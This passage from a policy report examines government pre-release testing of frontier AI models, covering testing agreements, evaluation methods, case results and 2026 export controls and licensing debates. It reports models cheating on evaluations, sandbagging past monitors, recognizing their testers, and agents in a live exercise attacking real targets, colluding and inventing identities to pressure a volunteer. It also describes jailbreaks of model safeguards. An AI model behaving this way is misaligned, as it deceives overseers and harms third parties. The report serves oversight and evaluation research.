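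Because a memorandum of understanding is not legally binding, neither side can normally sue over it. If OpenAI sent its next model to the center a week late, or not at all, the center could complain but could not get a court to order delivery. NIST calls the three newer documents only "agreements", so they may take another form.

Some legal duties apply whatever the memorandum contains. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised government testing but refused to allow it might face a case. Such a case is harder to bring if the memorandum is not public.

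A company that declines to sign, or signs and later leaves, faces no penalty. It loses the testers' advice and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. It may keep other connections with the government. Meta, for instance, accepted the August framework, although the center has never announced an agreement with the company.

The center can't block a release under a memorandum because Congress has not given NIST that power, and a company can't grant it by signing. A company could, however, promise in an enforceable contract to hold a model back until the testers had finished, and the government could sue if the company broke that promise. Federal laboratories already sign binding contracts with private partners, and the center's research agreement with OpenMined is of a type that Congress created for this purpose. But a contract to delay would bind only the companies that signed it, and companies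 would have little reason to sign while their rivals stayed free to launch.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on voluntary AI promises comes from the eight White House commitments of July 2023. The companies promised to test their models with inside and outside experts, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

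The government created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and searched for what each of the 16 companies had published about its conduct up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

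The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. If no company got full marks, as the paper also reports, only the lower figure is possible. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but that figure is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and mostly got their points automatically. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

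These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights very well and, for good reason, publish nothing about it. The scoring was also generous in places, since a company kept its point for a helpful step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but companies already had a reason to do that, because it advertises their products.

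The result most relevant to the testing agreements is the one for sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, both by signing the memorandums of August 2024. FedScoop observed at the time that these went deeper than the earlier commitments because they let officials review the models. So a vague promise led to real access for two companies about 13 months later. Google and Microsoft had made the same promise on the same day but announced nothing comparable with the center until May 2026.

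Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as keeping them, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public verify the result, for instance through a report after six months. The September 2026 accord follows this advice only in part. The companies promised to hire independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But Rugaber and colleagues write that the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, which falls short of public verification.

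### Defects to look for in the text

A reader with no technical training could check a draft agreement for most of its weaknesses. NIST has not mentioned protection against any of the following, though the unpublished texts may contain some:

- **No minimum testing time.** A related fault is a clock that starts when the company announces a model, even if the testers don't yet have a version that works.
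- **Coverage at the company's discretion.** Words such as "major" or "significant" need a definition, or somebody other than the company to apply them.
- **No duty to supply reduced safeguards.** "May provide" and "where appropriate" leave the company free to refuse the access that weapons tests need.
- **Nothing about later changes.** The company can alter the model after the tests and still cite the results.
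- **No limit on use within government.** Any agency could then take what the testers learn and use it for its own purposes.
- **No duty to respond to findings.** The company can receive a warning, ignore it and leave no record of its reasons.
- **No right to publish.** The public may never learn that a test took place, let alone that the model did badly.
- **Exit or amendment without notice.** A company could leave just before a difficult launch, or the two sides could quietly agree to weaker tests.

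## Testing a model before release

An agreement gives the testers a model for a limited time, so they have to decide in advance what to look for. The US center's mandate names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but these subjects are too broad to test directly. The evaluators instead work out which abilities someone would need to do harm, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program or interpreting a DNA sequence, and choose tasks that need the same abilities.

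### How an evaluation proceeds

The fullest public accounts of the procedure date from 2024, when the American and British testing bodies were both called AI Safety Institutes. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), a technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes included software development because a model that can't do something dangerous by itself might help build a program that can. For biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. It avoided textbook questions because models already answered those about as well as experts, so it would have learned little from a slightly higher score.

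The company then gives the testers access to the model, often to a version with reduced safeguards. Testing that version also gives an idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Testers usually measure a model's ability by running it as an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as answering questions. Their software sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out on an isolated computer, and the result goes into the next message. This continues until the model solves the task or runs out of steps. Before running the full set of tasks, staff test the setup on a small practice set and fix any instructions or settings that handicap the model.

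Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of one set of hacking challenges at least once in ten tries, but its average success rate on a single try was 35%. The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, because attackers can see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. The single-try figure is the better guide for tasks where the user can't recognize a correct answer.

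Safeguards need a separate test, on a version of the model that has them switched on. Experts look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a whole class of such requests. Testers can report the share of prohibited requests that the model answered, or the hours of expert work needed to get those answers. The hours are more informative when skilled testers nearly always succeed eventually. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system tested, but the effort needed to find them rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

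A score means little without a comparison, so the 2024 testers ran the same tasks on models that had been public for months and whose real-world effects people could already observe. They also compared the model with human experts where they could.

Finally, the testers report their findings to the company, which makes repairs before they test again. The second test matters because a repair may block one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. It is also the easiest step to skip when a launch date is close.

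### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after the institutes had shared their findings with the company. US AISI and UK AISI published the results four weeks later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In the American tests, Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best of three earlier models, which solved 35%. The standard error on a score from 40 tasks is about seven percentage points, so the two models were effectively level. In the British tests, Sonnet scored 36% on challenges at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, compared with 29% for the best earlier model.

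Sonnet did better at AI development. On a scale where 100% is the largest improvement that people had made to a set of machine-learning models, it averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best earlier model. In biology, it scored far below human experts in most categories. But when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

American testers got past the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and British testers did so routinely using a mix of public and private ones. The institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems, and warned against treating any of the results as an indication of whether the model was safe to release.

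OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that it solved 18 of the same 40 hacking challenges, four more than the best earlier model. But in the British tests, o1 solved 79% of the easiest group of challenges, compared with 90% for the best earlier model, and both models solved 46% of the apprentice group.

The version OpenAI supplied may have caused some of that, because it had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and said a better-optimized version might do better. Comparing the British scores over time also requires care. All the models compared with o1 had also been in the Sonnet test, where none of them scored above 36% on the apprentice tasks. A month later the best of them scored 46%, so the testers had presumably changed the number of attempts, the agent software or the tasks.

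### Weaknesses found and repaired in 2025

By the following summer, the testers were working with companies for months at a time. The clearest example is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that CAISI found in it. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

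CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and learned otherwise only after further analysis. With less time, it might have reported nothing serious. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand the design, but it did the attack testing on the version that was already public. The testing protected users, but it wasn't a pre-deployment evaluation.

The British work on biological misuse began in May 2025, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their protections, and OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some of them by changing the product, retraining the filters, or changing how it enforced its policies. Toward the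 end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers several early versions of the filters, and models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It patched some of the weaknesses they found. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. The company doesn't say how many weaknesses the testers found in total or how long the repairs took.

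Both accounts come from the companies, which would have had little reason to publicize a warning they had ignored. But NIST confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work, and the accounts are specific enough to be credible. They are good evidence that government testers can find faults that the companies' own staff missed, but they can't show how often companies leave such faults unrepaired.

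### Mythos and the models after it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to a group of partners in critical industries, so they could prepare for a model exceptionally good at hacking. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington.

Within days, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave the public an independent measurement. It included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of characters. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

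Each of those challenges tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across several computers. So UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It later used a similar simulation to test Kimi K3. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack, based on results from April and May 2026.

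| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never; average of 16 steps | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, which every earlier model had failed, is better evidence that Mythos had improved. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* pointed out that a company can make a notable advance without releasing a new model.

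The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The institute also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute calculated that the figure for the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The later version of Mythos solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. The test has no harder tasks, so it can show that such a model is very capable but not how capable.

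UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The public therefore does not know whether the updates fixed the weakness.

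Less is public about the American review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed the model, and he called the process productive, but neither side has described the tests or their results. The published evidence about Astra's abilities comes mainly from OpenAI and a private tester. Since the release, UK AISI has found that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

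That result is awkward for OpenAI, which had called Astra its most aligned model to date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's own test, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. Both findings may be accurate, since the tests put the models in different situations. Six days after the release, OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

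### Cheating and test awareness

An agent may get the right answer without having the ability that the test was supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI searched its own past results for this problem, using an AI tool to read the logs and people to confirm what it found. The search covered three kinds of test:

- **Public hacking challenges.** GPT-5 found solutions online in three cases and the older o3 in one, across a set of 40 challenges.
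- **Repairing software.** Among 498 tasks, o3 twice looked up how the real programmers had fixed the fault. Another model, o4-mini, passed five by satisfying the automatic checks without properly fixing the program.
- **Exploiting known flaws.** On a set of 15 tasks, five models achieved the required effect without using the flaw in question. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially written request, and instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

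Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests, and unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one hacking challenge. CAISI cautions that its tool may have missed some cases. When a test has only 15 tasks, even a few false successes make the model look more dangerous than it is.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found in July 2026 that every model it examined had tried to cheat on its hacking tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute uses "cheating" for any action outside the rules, without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone. Asking the models about it afterward didn't help much, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning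 often left it out. The institute's staff therefore read the logs by hand before publishing a result, which there may not be time to do in a pre-release test.

The opposite error is more worrying for safety. A model that recognizes a test might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade those monitors, so the result shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, not that it does so unprompted. Recognizing a test may not be hard. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent inside an isolated computer and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

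Reading the logs is the main defense against both problems, and it requires people who are free to examine them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, raises a related concern about the classified cyber benchmark under the June 2026 order. It argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch the agency's errors, because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. CAISI found in its own tests that somebody had left the solution to one hacking challenge in a file the agents could open, and there is no reason to think classified tests are free of such mistakes.

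### Too little time, too few tools

Testers have weeks to learn what a model can do, while users will have years. The institutes that tested Sonnet in 2024 expected the public to find techniques they had missed for improving its performance and getting past its safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, so a determined user could afford many more attempts.

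Tools can matter as much as time, as Sonnet's results with the bioinformatics software showed, and so can computing power. On the tasks it uses to track progress, UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or short pieces of text, so that it can compare results from different years. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. On the simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit.

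Giving a model more freedom makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise with seven models, with internet access on and the companies' cyber filters off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing the behavior, which had begun three days earlier.

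Irregular, a private testing company, had a similar accident in the same month. A fictional target in one of its exercises happened to have the same name as a real website. A faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet, and one of them broke into the real site. OpenAI (2026) describes both incidents. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Those controls are necessary, but they will make some tests less like a real attack, and testers will have to allow for that when they interpret a low score.

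### What a clean result shows

Suppose that testers give a model 50 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. They can't conclude that it will always fail. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make this chance 5%:

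p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 50 attempts, p is 5.8%, so the model might succeed about once in 17 tries. With 300 attempts, the limit falls to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

A 6% success rate is less reassuring the more often an attacker can try. At that rate, someone who makes 12 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance. A low rate is more reassuring when each attempt is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention, which is one reason to judge a model's safeguards and the company's monitoring together.

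The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Fifty attempts may really be ten attempts at each of five tasks. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge that one task requires, it will probably fail that task all ten times, and the last nine failures add very little information. Statisticians estimate the number of independent attempts that such a set is worth as

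n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ measures how strongly attempts at the same task succeed or fail together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If ρ is 0.5, the 50 attempts are worth about nine, and the model's true success rate could be as high as 28%. If ρ is 1, they are worth five, and the limit is 45%. Adding more tasks would therefore help much more than repeating the same ones. For the same reason, the 2024 institutes calculated their margins of error from the number of tasks and not from the number of attempts.

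A shared fault can spoil attempts at different tasks too. If the testers' software misreads a model's output, as could easily have happened with o1, the model may fail every task regardless of its ability. Runs can also affect one another directly. During the July 2026 incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts it had set up. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's model had left exposed.

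More attempts can't rule out sandbagging, because a model that is holding back may fail 300 times as easily as 50. The figures also don't cover methods that the testers didn't try. A model could fail all 50 attempts in either a strong test or a weak one, so a careful report of a clean result would give the number of different tasks, the number of attempts at each, the tools and computing power allowed, and whether anyone had read the logs.

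### What government testers add

A company knows its model better than any outsider and can test it for longer. OpenAI spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards before the 2025 launches. A company can also offer the public rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic says this brings in many reports from people with very different skills. Private testers such as Irregular add specialist knowledge and an outside view, though the company whose model they test may also be their customer.

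Government testers are valuable mainly for what they know. Some of them know weapons secrets, which is a strong reason to test at the federal level. Government experts can also judge things that automatic scoring can't measure. For example, cyber experts from the NSA and CISA read the logs of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

Governments can also run the same tests on rival companies' models. When UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos, readers could compare the two without relying on either company's choice of test. Companies' results are much harder to compare. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "critical" level, partly because the model had broken through the defenses of a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could exploit serious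 flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets or definitions of "hardened". The US government might be able to settle the question, but it hasn't published anything about Astra.

### Whether a test changed a release

To show that a government test changed a release, someone would need a finding dated before the launch, a record of the company's plans at that time, and evidence that the company then changed the model, its safeguards, its launch date or who could use it. Without the record of plans, outsiders can't tell whether the company responded to the finding or would have made the same change anyway. A second test would show whether the change worked.

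Britain's work with OpenAI in 2025 comes closest. It began before two launches, OpenAI says what it changed, and the testers repeatedly attacked the improved versions. But the launches went ahead, and nobody has said that the findings delayed them.

Mythos and Astra are better-known cases of restraint, and the published evidence indicates that the restraint came from the companies. Anthropic announced its limits on Mythos before UK AISI published its results, and no public evidence shows that a government finding led to those limits. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release after its own early tests could not rule out the critical level. The US government did force two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, but only after their release.

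There is good evidence that government tests have led companies to fix their safeguards, but no public evidence that they have delayed or prevented a launch. That may have happened in private, since the center has published few of its evaluations and companies do not have to disclose that a bad result delayed a model. The center could answer the question without helping attackers by publishing, for each evaluation, the dates of its access and its report, the number of serious findings, and how many it had confirmed as fixed by the day of release.

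## Deciding what happens when a test finds danger

Testers sometimes find a danger that the company disputes or can't fix before launch. NIST has not disclosed any terms in the testing agreements that cover this situation, so the government has to rely on persuasion or on powers that Congress granted for other purposes. It used both within two weeks in June 2026.

### Six possible responses

The table lists a government's options from weakest to strongest.

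| Response | Legal authority needed in the US | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | None beyond the agreement that gave access | CAISI told OpenAI about two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 |
| Public report | The agency's general power to publish, within confidentiality terms and trade secrets law | CAISI and UK AISI published Kimi K3's hacking results in July 2026 |
| Requested delay | None, because the company may refuse | By officials' account, they asked Anthropic to pause its newest models in June 2026 |
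| Limited release | None if the company agrees; otherwise a statute | OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to selected partners |
| Ordered withdrawal | A statute that covers both the model and the danger | The Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| License | An act of Congress, for AI releases in general | None for AI; new medicines need one |

Private advice works when the company agrees that the problem is serious. A public report adds pressure from customers, though it may also help attackers find weaknesses. Officials need no legal authority to request a delay, but the company's answer will depend partly on what it expects them to do if it refuses.

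According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), President Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order alone, because courts would have blocked it immediately.

If officials can only order a model's withdrawal, it stays on the market unless they act, so an agency that is slow or short of staff will leave dangerous models in use. Licensing keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, which means the same agency will hold back harmless models.

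### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses the US center, has only a consulting role.

The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The White House's published text makes the government's access subject to protections against leaks, theft and insider misuse.

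The order doesn't define "trusted partner" and sets no deadline for releasing the model to the public. Just Security points out that a developer and the government could limit a model to a small group indefinitely.

The order also does not specify what should happen if a test finds danger. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what would happen if the 30 days ran out while the government and the developer still disagreed about a fix. Formally, the developer could go ahead. But it could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. An earlier draft, also voluntary, would have allowed 90 days, according to The Washington Times (2026).

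Section 3(c) states that nothing in the early-access section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as authority to require a license, but their other legal powers are unchanged. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the section creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

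### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a much smaller group. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could access either version. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Since it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it switched both versions off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the license requirement as the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

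The reported trigger was a warning from another company that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The government gave more than one reason. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded from this that officials wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and chose export controls because they would do that.

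David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, also defended the action. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the controls were a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that resist every attack, so a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted Congress to give the government the power to stop releases through a fair and transparent process.

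Outsiders can't tell which side was right about the danger, because the government has not published its evidence. Each side's account also has a gap. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention a request to withdraw the model, and the administration hasn't explained why similar abilities in other companies' models were acceptable.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and who could restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had completed the interagency review that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau,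 later told a House committee that there had been no such review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

The controls also kept the models from people who could have used them for defense. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering their work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America in the lead "while safeguarding our security".

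Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two restricted models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

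### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to a small set of government-approved partners. The offices cited security concerns and were still building the framework for testing such models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

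OpenAI agreed, though it had planned an ordinary public launch. It released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June and shared the participants' names with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. It did not want the process to become "the long-term default", because that would keep the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

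CAISI then did further testing while company staff met officials. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, and it became available to the public two days later. According to Fortune, Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The government delayed a general release by about two weeks, but nobody has published a test result that led to the request or a list of the changes OpenAI made. The delay may have followed a specific finding, or officials may have wanted more time with a powerful model two weeks after the trouble over Fable 5.

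### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published the text, despite a lawsuit and a letter from more than 25 organizations.

Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By those accounts, the framework covers models that have private weights, state-of-the-art capabilities, and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, only some employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials from several offices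 carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more reliable but leaves less time to fix problems.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests are voluntary and assess hacking ability. These accounts do not indicate what score would lead officials to ask for a delay, or what officials would do if a company declined. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops a company from sharing a model with foreign governments. UK AISI would need an answer to that question because it tests many of the same models.

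Excluding open models from the framework is hard to justify on security grounds. Early testing matters most for these models because nobody can recall them after release. The administration may have reasoned that few open American models are as capable as the best closed ones, or it may have wanted to encourage open releases, as its Action Plan does. Neither reason would help much if a developer released an unusually dangerous open model.

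### Whether this is licensing in practice

The administration says it has no licensing system. The order disclaims one, the framework invites companies to take part, and the June controls dealt with a specific risk from two models. This is mostly right as a description of the law, since no statute or published rule requires an American developer to get permission before releasing a model at home.

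Critics on the left and right reply that the government has the same control without the law. Adam Conner, a vice president at the progressive Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may have a model. He thinks no single step created a licensing system, but the June controls turned every later request into an implicit threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion on 26 June and complained that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get permission.

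The government ordered Fable 5 withdrawn from the market after its release. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI held off on general release until officials agreed to it, which is much closer to licensing, even though OpenAI had accepted the arrangement. A developer of a leading closed model would now be reckless to launch over the government's objection, so "licensing in practice" is a fair description for that handful of companies. It doesn't fit smaller developers or those that publish their models' weights, and the public record contains no case of the government keeping a model off the market permanently.

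People who accept this description still disagree about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also argues that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the existing system the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts after customers already depend on a model.

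Others oppose requiring any approval before release. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and eventually include restrictions on a model's output. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that licensing would protect established companies from new rivals, and that industry standards should develop from experience instead.

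The worry about leverage is well founded, given how much Anthropic had to promise to get its models back. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. After the June controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Pentagon's decision to expel the company. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the controls, but they have no way to prove this because the system has no published standards.

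AEI's alternative, learning from experience, suits products whose failures are small enough to learn from. But it offers no guidance on what officials should do if a developer won't delay releasing a model that could disable hospitals next week.

The best argument for fast executive action is that writing a regulation takes months, and a public warning could tell attackers about a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Semafor's defense of the later secrecy is milder. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new abilities, some of which the government would want to keep private anyway.

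These arguments justify an immediate temporary stop if the danger is real, but not withholding the reasons from the company or leaving the restriction without an end date. The government doesn't need to control the launch to get a head start.

### Export controls and free speech

The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the use of this familiar tool against every foreign national in the world as unprecedented.

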